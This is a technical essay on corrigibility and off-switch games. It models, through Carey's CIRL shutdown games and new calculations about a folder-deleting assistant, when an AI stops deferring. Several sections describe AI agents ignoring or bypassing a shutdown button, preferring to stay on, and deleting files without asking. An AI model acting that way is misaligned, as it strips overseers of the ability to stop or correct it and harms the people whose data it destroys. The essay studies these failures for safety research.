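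A commenter on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay about correcting AI systems step by step, rejects the objection for a different reason. The essay argues that an agent which merely updates on corrections "stops being corrigible after some number of updates". The commenter replies that a Bayesian never stops updating, just as people would change their minds about sunrises if the sun failed to rise a few times. The commenter thinks that fully updated deference sets an impossible standard, because a rational agent would have to let people change their minds indefinitely and never conclude that they were confused or untruthful. In the commenter's view, people who correct an AI only for good reasons wouldn't run out of influence over it. About 30 bits of evidence that they wanted to shut it down should make it look for an explanation it hadn't considered.

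In the two-state game, 30 bits is about seven refusals. The commenter is right that no number of approvals would make a refusal worthless as evidence, but wrong that a confident belief is as likely to fall as to rise at the next update. Only the average confidence after the update has to equal the current level. At 95 per cent confidence, the assistant has a 90.5 per cent chance of hearing "proceed", which raises its confidence to 99.7 per cent, and a 9.5 per cent chance of hearing "off", which lowers it to 50 per cent.

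The larger difficulty is that an agent can update only on corrections it receives. Once the assistant deletes folders without proposing it first, the researcher can't say "off" until she notices that something is missing, and by then it may have deleted many more. It remains open to correction in that it would still change its mind if she complained, but she can no longer stop a deletion in advance.

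An agent that is right about a person's wishes can still do harm if it stops asking her. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions in a footnote that a robot that knew her utility function exactly might still lack some fact about the world and choose an action she knows is disastrous. The assistant's confidence p also accounts for this possibility, because p is its confidence that the action is good for her, not just that she wants it in general. If the assistant knows that she may have a fact it lacks, it still has a reason to ask. Her wishes may also change after the assistant has learned them.

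Alexander thinks the dispute between MIRI and CHAI depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that it could never correct. If that couldn't happen, the assistant would stop deferring only when it was nearly always right, and most of the refusals it avoided by not deferring would have been mistakes. But an assistant with a wrong model might stop deferring just as soon. If the researcher needed the drafts and the assistant was sure that she didn't, letting her decide would have saved each folder 95 per cent of the time.

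## What if the agent is confident and wrong?

An assistant that is wrongly sure the researcher has finished with her drafts will delete them without asking, just as it would if it were right. Whether her objections can then correct that belief depends on which part of its model is wrong.

The agent's prior may be too confident. Suppose it starts 99.9 per cent sure that a person wants a folder gone, when the evidence supports only 60 per cent. It can still correct this error. If it assumes she is right 95 per cent of the time, three refusals in a row lower its confidence to 13 per cent.

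A prior that gives the truth zero probability is much harder to correct, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, however strong the evidence. This usually happens because the designer left a possibility out of the model. For example, a designer who assumes that nobody needs a folder left unopened for a year may build a model with no state in which the researcher needs it.

The assistant can also be right about what she wants and wrong about what would give it to her. It might know that she wants to keep her drafts but believe that the delete command moves them to an archive. Asking her again whether she wants to keep them won't expose the mistake.

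Murray-Smith and colleagues list three components that govern an active inference agent: its prior preferences, a forward model of how the world will change, and an observation model of what the agent will see. An error can be in any of these distributions, or in the agent's initial belief about hidden states.

| Fault | Wrong distribution | What belief updating does |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident prior | P(s), the initial belief about what she wants | Corrects it, given enough contrary evidence |
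| Truth left out | P(s), which has no entry for the true state | Moves belief around among the states that are listed |
| Wrong mapping from wishes to outcomes | P(o \| s, π), the outcome predicted for each state and policy, or the preferences C | Improves the belief about s, which the agent then turns into a wrong prediction or a wrong score |

A designer can also let the agent learn P(o | s, π). The agent would then gradually correct errors in that distribution by observing how the researcher fares after each deletion, though some deletions would have to happen first. It could not correct an error in C this way, because C encodes what the agent wants and no observation counts as evidence against that.

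### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a wrong mapping in a series of small games. In each game, a human recommends actions to an AI, which decides whether to take them. The AI doesn't know the value of θ, a parameter that determines what is good for the human and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It assumes that she recommends the best action more than 99 per cent of the time.

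In the simplest game, a safe action is worth 1 to her and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 90 per cent of runs, the AI has this reward function. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has made a sign error and the AI has 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it always takes that action, even though it is still uncertain about θ and its prior over θ is correct. Her recommendations don't help, because an AI with the faulty function treats any recommendation of the safe action as a mistake.

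The sign error and the harmful value of θ coincide in 5 per cent of runs. Each of these runs loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No run can earn more than 2, so the human cannot make the expected value positive. With the best recommendations, the expected value is −1.05, compared with 1.5 if the AI always had the right function.

Carey then adds a shutdown button and tests the result against four conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015. A corrigible AI should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself. It should also have an incentive to create sub-agents only if they obey shutdown commands. The payoffs of 100 and 0.01 below come from the conference version, Carey (2018).

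| Game | What the AI with the sign error does | Value to the human | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky action | Negative | None (a baseline) |
| Button, with the AI free to disobey | Ignores the shutdown order | Negative | Shutting down when someone presses the button |
| Button, with obedience hard-coded | Shuts down | 0.9 | None |
| Hard-coded, but the AI can avoid the button | Avoids it and takes the risky action | Negative | Not preventing the press; obedient sub-agents |
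| As above, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an AI without the error | 0 | Not pressing its own button |
| Shutdown pays what the AI would otherwise expect; avoiding the button costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 | None |
| As above, but avoiding the button earns 0.01 | Avoids it and takes the risky action | Negative | Not preventing the press; obedient sub-agents |

The value of 0.9 comes from a simple policy in which the human recommends the safe action and then orders a shutdown. An AI with the right function takes the safe action and earns 1. An AI with the wrong one heads for the risky action, reaches the button and stops, which earns 0. (She could raise the value to 1.45 by allowing the risky action whenever θ is 0.)

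Hard-coding stops working once the AI can bypass the button. The faulty AI thinks anyone who pressed it would be making a mistake, so it avoids even the small risk of a press. Carey treats this as equivalent to an AI removing the parts of itself that would carry out a shutdown, which is why the same games violate the condition on sub-agents.

The last two games test *utility indifference*, which means giving the AI the same utility for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This version sets that amount once the AI has reached the button, so the AI can still prefer to go there or to avoid it. If bypassing the button would lose the AI a hundredth of a unit, it accepts shutdown. If bypassing it would gain the AI a hundredth of a unit, perhaps because it could reuse the button's parts, it does so and the human can lose 50.

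In an active inference version, θ is the hidden state and the error is in P(o | s, π), the predicted effect of the risky action on the human. With κ = 1 and even odds on θ, the faulty agent assigns a pragmatic value of 28 to carrying on and 0 to shutting down. Epistemic value can't make up the difference, because the agent can learn at most 0.69 nats about θ.

The guarantees in *The Off-Switch Game* are for an AI whose beliefs about the reward are correct, so they don't cover these games. Carey says that, with small changes to the games, a wrong prior would cause the same failures, and a wrong discount rate, which sets how much the AI values later rewards, would cause related ones.

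### When refusals count against the person

An overconfident prior looks like the mildest of these faults when the researcher's reliability is fixed at 95 per cent, because three refusals are enough to correct it. But if the assistant is unsure how reliable she is, each refusal is evidence about her reliability as well as about the folder. The example below is a new calculation, again with κ = 1.

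Suppose the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that deleting a folder would be good for its user. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she is right 95 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance that she is right only 60 per cent of the time. It would delete the folder at once if it could, so its designer makes it propose the deletion several times before it can choose for itself. Each time, she considers the proposal afresh and presses the off switch.

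| Presses | Confidence that deleting is good | Chance that she is only 60% reliable | Act | Wait | Confidence with her reliability fixed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 47% | 0.98 | 0.78 | 98% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 88% | 0.78 | 0.53 | 13% |
| 5 | 59% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.04% |

After three presses, the assistant is still 89 per cent sure that it should delete the folder, and it now thinks she is probably unreliable. Acting scores 0.78 and waiting scores 0.53. Her next answer would provide only about 0.07 nats of information, not enough to change the choice. If the assistant had held her reliability fixed at 95 per cent, its confidence would have fallen to 13 per cent and it would have deferred.

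The assistant has reasoned correctly. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time would wrongly refuse three times in a row only once in 8,000, while someone who is right 60 per cent of the time would do so about once in 16. Since the assistant began by giving only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the deletion was bad, the better explanation is that the researcher is unreliable. Her first two refusals even make it less willing to wait, because they lower its trust in her faster than they lower its confidence in the deletion. She would have to press the switch five times before it deferred, or four if it considers what it would learn from her next answer.

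If the assistant's prior had given zero probability to the deletion being bad, it could treat her refusals only as evidence that she was unreliable. After three presses it would be 98 per cent sure that she was. Acting would still score 1, but the pragmatic value of waiting would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.61, and more presses would lower it further.

An overconfident prior can become almost as hard to change if the assistant allows for a person who is reliably wrong. Suppose it takes one percentage point from the 60 per cent hypothesis and gives it to the possibility that she is right only 5 per cent of the time. Such a person refuses good deletions exactly as often as a reliable person refuses bad ones, so the assistant cannot tell these two cases apart, however many refusals it sees. Its confidence would never fall below about 92 per cent, however often she pressed the switch.

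Adam Gleave gives an everyday example in the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. An AI is convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream, but the person asks for chocolate. The AI may conclude that the person is biased against admitting to such plain tastes, and serve vanilla anyway.

People reason in a similar way. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected, and lowered their belief in a claim when an unreliable source made it. *Knowledge through social networks* describes a simpler strategy, which is to assume that all unfamiliar sources are moderately reliable, say 66 per cent. That wouldn't help the researcher, because an assistant that fixed her reliability at 66 per cent would still be 99.3 per cent sure of the deletion after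 three presses.

Judging the researcher's reliability on other matters would help more. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) argues that background beliefs about a source can prevent the corrections that Bayesian learning would otherwise make. It considers a second level of learning, at which an agent assesses its own judgements of reliability by looking at a source's consistency, predictive accuracy and agreement with other sources. Suppose the assistant had first checked the researcher's answers to 20 settled questions and found that 19 were right. It would then be almost certain that she was the reliable kind, and three presses would lower its confidence in the deletion to 14 per cent. But it is hard to find questions about her wishes that the assistant can settle without relying on her word.

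### When the agent can't represent her reasons

The researcher's refusals may look like mistakes because she cares about something that the assistant's model leaves out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates this problem. In each round, a human orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot can follow the order or choose another action. Every action has ten numerical features, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of them. The human knows the weights but sometimes gives poor orders. The robot must estimate the weights from her orders.

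With the right features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when that was the best action available. This served the human better than blind obedience would have. A less rational human eventually gained more, but the gain took longer because her orders were noisier evidence of what she wanted.

Milli and colleagues then changed the number of features the robot could see. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots with extra features were more obedient than those with the right ones, and still eventually reached the maximum gain because they learned to ignore the extras. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of too many features.

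Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that a robot whose model is missing relevant features can end up "just being confidently wrong". It may disobey from the first round and never really recover. He thinks an AI should weigh up whether to obey only if its designers have identified the relevant features well, as they roughly have for a self-driving car. Otherwise, he thinks it should defer, at least for a long initial period.

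Some orders reveal that the assistant is missing a feature. Suppose it describes folders only by age and size, and it can delete one of three. One is new and small, one is old and large, and one is exactly halfway between them on both. The researcher tells it to delete the middle one. No weighting of age and size makes that folder a better choice than both of the others, so the assistant can't explain her order except as a mistake. She chose the folder because it is a duplicate, and the assistant has no feature for that.

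Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for missing features. Their robot uses *maximum likelihood*, which picks the weights that make the person's past orders most probable and uses no prior. With a suitable limit on the size of the weights, such a robot always follows the first order it hears if some weighting would make that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys every order during a "burn-in" period and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had heard no others. If it often wouldn't have, it is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to decide for itself. With a burn-in of ten orders, robots with missing features did better than they had without the test, and robots with the right features did just as well as before.

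The test doesn't carry over directly to an active inference agent, because the agent has a prior. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a prior may reject even the first order it receives, though some weighting would explain that order, and they don't know of a simple property that could replace the test for such a robot. One candidate is surprise, because if the researcher's orders keep surprising the assistant, its variational free energy will stay high and its model is probably missing something.

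Carey shows how an agent could pass either check and still be dangerous. In Carey's example, an AI treats two different actions as one and always performs the worse one. Suppose the assistant records both "archive" and "delete" as "remove". During the burn-in, the researcher archives every old folder. The assistant sees her choose "remove" each time, predicts this perfectly and is never surprised. When the burn-in ends, it starts deleting folders. If the better action were shutting down, the assistant could ignore shutdown orders permanently while believing it was doing what she always asked for. Steinhardt and Evans similarly note that machine learning in general is good at predicting the signals it observes but offers less assurance about hidden variables, such as what a person wants.

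Even when her behaviour surprises the agent, it may not know why. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes robots that estimate how rational a person's correction looks given the goals they can represent, and learn less from corrections that those goals explain poorly. As a result, the robots learned fewer wrong lessons from irrelevant actions. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops the idea and tests it with people guiding a robot arm. It reports that a robot with the wrong set of goals can still explain a person's behaviour fairly well and treat the rest as noise. It also reports that the method can't distinguish a wrong set of goals from a wrong model of how the person acts.

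This ambiguity is a particular problem for deference because the two explanations call for opposite responses. The assistant has less reason to consult the researcher if her refusals make no sense because she is careless, but more reason if they make no sense because its model leaves out her reasons. Murray-Smith and colleagues consider it a strength of active inference that an agent can treat much of what its model leaves out as uncertainty. But if the assistant treats it as uncertainty about her reliability, as in the example of the three presses, it will defer less.

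Hadfield-Menell said that an AI sometimes can't tell whether a person is irrational or its model of what she wants is missing a feature. A pattern of brain activity that predicts what she does next might represent the ice cream she is looking forward to, or it might trigger a tic that she dislikes. The AI can't tell which by observing her unless it makes some assumption about what counts as wanting something.

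### Which errors are harmless

Some errors in the model of a person do little damage. Milli and colleagues find that a maximum-likelihood robot's actions don't change if it misjudges how noisy the person's choices are, because the error multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats an expert with an unexpected noise level as having a rescaled reward.

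An active inference agent is more exposed to this error. Its prior doesn't rescale with the evidence, and Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a prior can choose differently if it assumes the wrong noise level. Rescaling the utilities would also change how much the agent values a nat of information relative to the researcher's welfare. In the two-state game, the agent also uses the researcher's error rate to decide whether to defer. Leaving curiosity aside, an assistant that thought she was wrong 20 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 5 per cent, would stop deferring at 80 per cent confidence instead of 95.

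Other errors are dangerous for almost any learner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses which mistakes a method that infers a reward function from behaviour can make and still find one with the same best policies as the true reward function. The standard models of behaviour can't guarantee this if they are wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future, or about how the world responds to her actions. For example, the researcher may keep copies of old drafts because she thinks the backup system is broken. An assistant that assumes she knows the backup works will conclude that she is attached to the copies. Prior knowledge about the true reward doesn't change these results much, according to the paper.

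Recent work on assistance games still depends on a good model of the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help build structures in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It warns that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could perform poorly with real people. In the games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, both players know the prior over goals, and what the robot learns from a human's action depends on the whole policy it attributes to the human. If that policy is wrong, the robot can misread everything the human does.

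*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls the inference of rewards from behaviour "highly brittle" to such errors. It suggests collecting examples of how people behave on tasks where the reward is already known, and using them to train a system to infer rewards from behaviour. Like the 20 settled questions, these examples give the system evidence about people that doesn't depend on its guesses about what they want.

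### Whether this is a special problem for deference

Gleave accepts that a wrong model is a problem for CIRL, but replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Gleave also doubts that the researchers who proposed CIRL ever thought it would secure corrigibility under the conditions Carey introduced. Hadfield-Menell's remarks to Filan support this. Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily a tool for analysis, and said that building the AI systems of 2021 as solutions to them would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the inference methods of the time couldn't keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty.

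The reply is fair, and a hard-coded switch can have bugs too. But Carey's objection is mainly that when deference comes from uncertainty, the error that makes people want to switch the AI off can also remove its reason to let them. People want a shutdown button for cases in which everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being right. Carey would rather rely on a small module that engineers can verify separately.

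Others in the same discussion look for ways to make the uncertainty more robust. One commenter thinks an irrational human is mostly manageable if the AI knows exactly how she is irrational. Another argues in reply that nobody can remove every error from a model of a person, and favours systems that stay uncertain between several models or don't use Bayesian inference at all.

Suppose that, in the example of the three presses, the assistant also gives a 1 per cent chance that the researcher has a good reason, not described by its model, to keep the folder. After three presses, its confidence that it should delete the folder falls to 42 per cent instead of 89. Waiting then scores 0.22 and acting scores −0.15, so it defers, and it would already have done so after two presses. The assistant doesn't need to know what her reason might be, only that her refusals would be more likely if she had one.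 This wouldn't help with Carey's sign error, because an assistant that correctly worked out that she needed the folder would then predict that deleting it was good for her.

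## Does it matter how precisely preferences are set?

A designer who can't rely on the assistant's beliefs could adjust its preferences instead. In active inference this usually means changing a "precision", an ambiguous term. Wen wants designers to write an agent's preferences as sentences, such as "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence". The 95 per cent could mean how sure the agent should be that its solution is simple, or how strongly it should want a simple one.

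In the off-switch game, "precision" can apply to the assistant's belief about what the researcher wants, to its prior preferences, or to its choice between policies.

When the assistant stops deferring depends largely on the precision of its belief about what the researcher wants. An assistant with no curiosity would stop once its confidence p passed 1 − ε, where ε is the researcher's error rate. The strength of its preferences wouldn't matter, because scaling every payoff equally doesn't change which option is best. The same is true in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, where a single agent plays the strategy with the highest expected reward. A designer could hold p down only by making the assistant ignore evidence, which would make it less useful. The preference precision κ and the policy precision γ don't affect its beliefs, so adjusting them looks like a way to keep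 it asking with less loss of usefulness.

### How strongly the agent prefers good outcomes

κ matters once the assistant weighs information against the researcher's welfare. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) uses a similar setting for agents that choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. When the setting is high, the agent becomes sensitive to risk and tends to give up exploring.

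The calculations that follow are new. They use the scores from the two-state game, with ε at 0.05 unless another value is given.

Suppose p is already above 1 − ε. By the assistant's estimate, letting the researcher decide then loses her p + ε − 1 on average, which counts as κ(p + ε − 1) nats. The assistant still defers if the information in her answer, I(p, ε), is worth more than that:

$$\kappa < \frac{I(p,\varepsilon)}{p+\varepsilon-1}$$

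The limit on κ falls from about 3.6 at 97 per cent confidence to 0.64 at 99 per cent and 0.05 at 99.9 per cent. As p approaches 1, the information in her answer approaches zero and the expected loss from her mistakes approaches ε, so once the assistant is certain, it does not defer for any κ above zero.

Published models often use values above these limits. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, a tutorial on fitting models to people's choices, sets log preferences of +4 for a reward, 0 for a neutral outcome and −4 for being trapped without a reward. The simulated person therefore expects a reward about 55 times more strongly than a neutral outcome. This is a κ of 4 on the scale used here. An assistant with that setting would no longer defer at 97 per cent confidence.

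Lowering κ adds only a few extra questions. In the example of the drafts, a designer would have to set κ below about 0.15 to make the assistant ask again after two approvals, below 0.008 after three, and below 0.0004 after four. Each extra question requires a κ about 20 times lower.

A low κ also makes the assistant give less weight to harm. With κ at 0.05, its preferences assign 35 per cent probability to the researcher benefiting, 33 per cent to nothing changing and 32 per cent to her being harmed. It asks her mainly because it values information for its own sake. If she were away and the assistant expected to see the result, it would delete a folder that it was 99 per cent sure she needed. The harm would count for only 0.049 nats, less than the 0.056 nats of information it would expect to gain.

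The limit on κ assumes that the assistant learns nothing from acting. If it always sees the results of its deletions, it learns more by acting than by deferring, and a low κ makes it stop deferring sooner. The last two columns give the confidence at which it stops.

| κ | Ratio of preferred probabilities, benefit to harm | Learning only from her answers | Seeing the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 99.8% | 27% |
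| 1 | 7.4 | 98.6% | 85% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 96.9% | 93% |
| 10 | 485 million | 96.0% | 94% |

As κ rises, both columns approach 95 per cent, the point at which a utility maximiser stops. A designer who doesn't know how much of its own results the assistant will see would probably do better with a high κ. A high κ slightly reduces deference in one case but avoids losing most of it in the other, and it keeps the assistant concerned about harm.

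Choosing the number is still guesswork, and Murray-Smith and colleagues expect that working out how to elicit and calibrate preferences for human behaviour will take significant research.

### Soft and hard goals in a small experiment

The navigation experiment by Torresan and colleagues is the closest published test of how the strength of a preference changes an agent's behaviour. The agents had to cross the three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite corner. A *hard goal* put nearly all the preferred probability on one tile, while a *soft goal* spread it according to each tile's distance from the goal. Some agents also had *goal shaping*, a separate preference for each step along a route. Each of the four combinations had ten agents, and each agent played 200 episodes of five steps.

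| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard goals, with shaping | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth |
| Soft goals, with shaping | Slower to learn, and some agents still failed in several later episodes |
| Soft goal, no shaping | On the goal tile 15% of the time |
| Hard goal, no shaping | On the goal tile 14.2% of the time |

The shortest route reaches the goal only at the fifth step, so an agent could score at most 20 per cent in the last two rows. Both kinds of unshaped agent improved at first, did much worse around episode 50 and then recovered. In most later episodes at least 60 per cent of them reached the goal.

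A hard goal therefore helped when the designer also supplied the route, but did slightly worse than a soft goal when the agent had to find its own. That difference was 0.8 percentage points with ten agents of each kind, which is weak evidence that soft goals are better.

Shaping also limited what the agents learned about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents, which had learned more routes, might cope better if a route were blocked.

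The unshaped agents also came to rate some routes that fail above routes that work. This happens because risk, the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, can be lower when an agent doesn't know where a step will lead. Suppose a hard goal gives probability 0.97 to the goal tile and divides the rest equally among the other eight. A step that is certain to land on a particular one of those eight carries a risk of 5.6 nats. A step that is equally likely to land on any of the nine tiles carries only 2.8, because a flat prediction is closer to the preferred distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong tile. A correct route spends three steps on other tiles before it reaches the goal, for a total risk of about 16.8 nats, while four steps with flat predictions total about 11.1.

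Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore and found that soft goals limited it. The agents still usually succeeded because they chose each move by adding up the support for it across all policies, instead of following the single policy they rated highest.

The experiment tests navigation and has no person to ask or off switch, so it doesn't test deference. But the arithmetic suggests one way a hard goal could weaken deference. If the assistant wanted the job finished at every step, waiting for an answer would be familiar but would leave the job unfinished at that step. An untried way around the researcher could then look less risky than waiting.

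Strong preferences can also narrow what an agent learns when nobody has given it a route. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that forages on a six-by-six grid and dies if its food, water or oxygen runs out. In one version, the agent's preference for food or water grew with its need, which improved survival on average across 72 test layouts. In separate learning runs, agents with these preferences experienced a smaller range of bodily states, by about 7 to 12 percentage points. Their models of their own bodies were slightly more accurate for the states they experienced but less accurate overall.

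An assistant with strong preferences might likewise learn a lot about the folders it usually handles and little about the rest. Its confidence would then be a poor guide when an unusual folder came up. (Grimbly and colleagues also use the symbol κ, but theirs measures how reliable the agent's bodily signals are, which is closer to 1 − ε here.)

### When the agent prefers to stay on

So far, the assistant has had no preference about being switched off, apart from what it means for the researcher. Suppose instead that its prior preferences put shutdown d nats below nothing changing. If the researcher never makes mistakes, waiting has a pragmatic value of κp − d(1 − p), and acting has a pragmatic value of κp − κ(1 − p). Leaving epistemic value aside, waiting beats acting by

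$$(\kappa - d)(1-p)$$

When the deletion is good, waiting and acting lead to the same result. When it is bad, waiting ends in shutdown and acting harms the researcher, so the choice depends on which outcome the assistant wants less. At any confidence short of certainty, it waits if d is smaller than κ and acts if d is larger.

When d is larger than κ, doubt also gives the assistant a reason not to defer. The less sure it is that she wants the folder gone, the more likely she is to switch the assistant off, and the more it gains by not asking. It would even delete a folder it was certain she needed rather than switch itself off.

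A smaller d also matters if the researcher can make mistakes. With κ at 1, a 5 per cent error rate and again no curiosity, a d of 0.5 lowers the point at which the assistant stops deferring, from 95 per cent to about 86 per cent. If d equals κ, the assistant never defers.

A designer might accidentally give shutdown a very large d. Active inference models of animals commonly make death or starvation extremely improbable under the agent's preferences. When hunger or thirst becomes critical, Grimbly and colleagues give tiles that won't relieve it a log preference of −500, which makes them around 10²¹⁷ times less probable than a neutral outcome under those preferences. In a foraging simulation, this keeps the agent looking for water. If a designer gave an assistant the same log preference for being off, and κ were 1, waiting at 99 per cent confidence would score about 5 nats worse than acting.

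The researcher's answer carries too little information to make up for that. At 99 per cent confidence it carries 0.056 nats, and no yes-or-no answer can carry more than 0.69. Even if the penalty were much milder, with a preferred probability of one in a million (a d of about 13.8), an assistant that learned only from her answers would act alone at any confidence below about 99.999 per cent. Above that, curiosity would make it wait, but only because it expected almost no chance of hearing "off".

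### Averaging over several sets of preferences

A designer who doesn't know how bad a mistaken deletion would be could give the assistant several candidate sets of preferences, with a weight on each. The assistant then has to combine them. It can average the log preferences, or it can average the preferences and take the logarithm afterwards:

$$\sum_i w_i \ln P(o\mid C_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln \sum_i w_i\, P(o\mid C_i)$$

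Here w_i is the weight on the set C_i. The two formulas look similar, but they treat unlikely disasters very differently.

Suppose the first set has a weight of 99 per cent and mildly favours deletion, with preferred probabilities of 0.55 for the folder being gone and 0.45 for it staying. The second set has a weight of 1 per cent and a preferred probability of one in a trillion for the folder being gone, because the drafts might be evidence in a court case. The researcher knows which set is right and decides accordingly. Without epistemic value, the three options score as follows.

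| Option | Mean of the log preferences | Log of the mean preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | −0.868 | −0.608 |
| Switch off and leave it | −0.791 | −0.786 |
| Propose and wait | −0.592 | −0.610 |

If the assistant averages the logs, the unlikely set lowers the score for deleting by 1 per cent of 27.6 nats. Deleting becomes the worst option and waiting the best by a wide margin, because the researcher would stop the deletion if that set were right.

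If the assistant averages the preferences first, the warning nearly disappears. The merged preferences assign a probability of about 0.54 to the folder being gone. Even if the second set gave that outcome a probability of zero, the score for deleting would fall by only −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats. Acting scores slightly higher than waiting, and the assistant has no pragmatic reason to ask, because the merged preferences stay the same whatever the researcher says.

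When the assistant averages the logs, an unlikely hypothesis can rule out an action if the hypothesis's weight times its penalty in nats exceeds the action's advantage under the other hypotheses. In this example, deleting scores worse than leaving the folder alone once the second set makes deletion less probable than about one in 400 million. Waiting beats deleting even with a milder penalty, as long as the second set ranks keeping the folder above deleting it.

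The two-state game averages log probabilities, since it averages κU over what the researcher might want. But people ordinarily combine uncertain distributions by averaging the probabilities themselves, so a programmer could easily do that without noticing how it affects deference.

Averaging logs is also risky, because it gives the same force to any extreme preference. If a set with a weight of 1 per cent scored shutdown at −500 and the rest were neutral, the average would give the assistant a d of 5, enough to stop it deferring even with κ at 4. Averaging the probabilities would give it a d of only about 0.01. So averaging logs protects the researcher only if none of the candidate sets gives shutdown an extremely low score.

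### Whether preferences harden with experience

An assistant that learns its own preferences can also come to prefer staying switched on, even if no one programmed that preference. Sajid and colleagues' agents count what they experience and turn the counts into preferences, which become more precise when the environment stays the same.

Suppose the assistant records after each decision whether it is on or off, starting with a count of one for each. After n decisions without a shutdown, it prefers being on by

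$$d = \ln(n+1)$$

After two decisions, d is 1.1, which exceeds a κ of 1. After 100 decisions it is 4.6, which exceeds a κ of 4. (These figures are the logarithm of the average preference the counts imply. Averaging the logs instead gives 1.5 and 5.2.) The preference grows quickly at first and then slowly, since doubling the number of recorded decisions adds about 0.7 nats.

Changing surroundings kept those agents' preferences vague. They wouldn't help here, because the assistant is on whenever it observes anything, even when its surroundings change. It observes nothing while it is off, so the count for "off" stays at one unless the assistant later reads a record of its own shutdowns.

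If the assistant learned its preference about the researcher in the same way, that preference would grow stronger too. After 100 satisfied reactions and no complaints, it would favour satisfaction over annoyance as strongly as a κ of about 2.3 favours a benefit over a harm. Its confidence about what she wants would probably have risen over the same period. If the assistant learns only from her answers, both changes bring it closer to the point where it stops deferring. If she had been annoyed 100 times instead, it would have come to prefer annoying her. *Active inference* notes that an agent can succeed by the theory's own definition without maximising the reward its environment offers.

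A fixed preference for the researcher to fare well avoids both problems. The designer can still let other preferences change where the task requires it. In an example from Murray-Smith and colleagues, a model of someone pointing at a screen switches its preference to a new target once the person has selected the previous one.

### How reliably the agent picks the best policy

The policy precision γ determines how closely the assistant's choices follow its scores. The assistant picks each policy with a probability proportional to the exponential of −γG. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe this kind of precision as an inverse temperature, so a low value makes choices more random. In the earlier calculations, γ was so high that the assistant always chose the best policy, but Grimbly and colleagues set it to 1, the default in the software they used.

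The table shows how often the assistant would choose each policy with κ at 1, when it learns only from the researcher's answers.

| Confidence p | γ | Act | Wait | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 10 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 62% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

With γ at 1, an assistant that is completely certain still defers 41 per cent of the time. But it defers at random, so it is no more likely to defer when it is wrong than when it is right. Over ten folders, it has a 99.6 per cent chance of acting alone at least once. The same randomness makes it act alone about a quarter of the time at 60 per cent confidence, when it has good reason to ask. If it were certain that the researcher needed a folder, it would still delete the folder 16 per cent of the time.

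When the assistant has nothing left to learn, its choices depend only on the product of γ and κ, so someone watching it couldn't tell whether it sometimes waits because its preferences are weak or because it chooses unreliably.

A low γ may not last, either. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* fits an active inference model to people's choices. In that model, the decision-maker starts with a belief about how precise its choices should be, then optimises that precision along with the choices. An assistant built this way would adjust γ as it worked, so its designer couldn't count on it staying at its starting value.

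If the assistant is certain and the researcher never makes mistakes, acting and waiting both score κ. The assistant then chooses them equally often at any γ, because a higher γ only magnifies differences between scores.

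## What could keep an agent deferring after it knows what people want?

Once the assistant is certain that a deletion is good, neither κ nor γ gives it a reason to wait for a researcher who makes mistakes. A designer could keep new doubts arising, or change how the assistant chooses so that deference doesn't depend on doubt. The calculations below are new, and use κ = 1 and a 5 per cent error rate unless stated otherwise.

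### Facts that only people know

A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* suggests that an assistant that knows what the researcher wants could still have reason to keep asking, because it may lack relevant facts. An active inference model can represent this by splitting the hidden state into the researcher's wishes and those facts.

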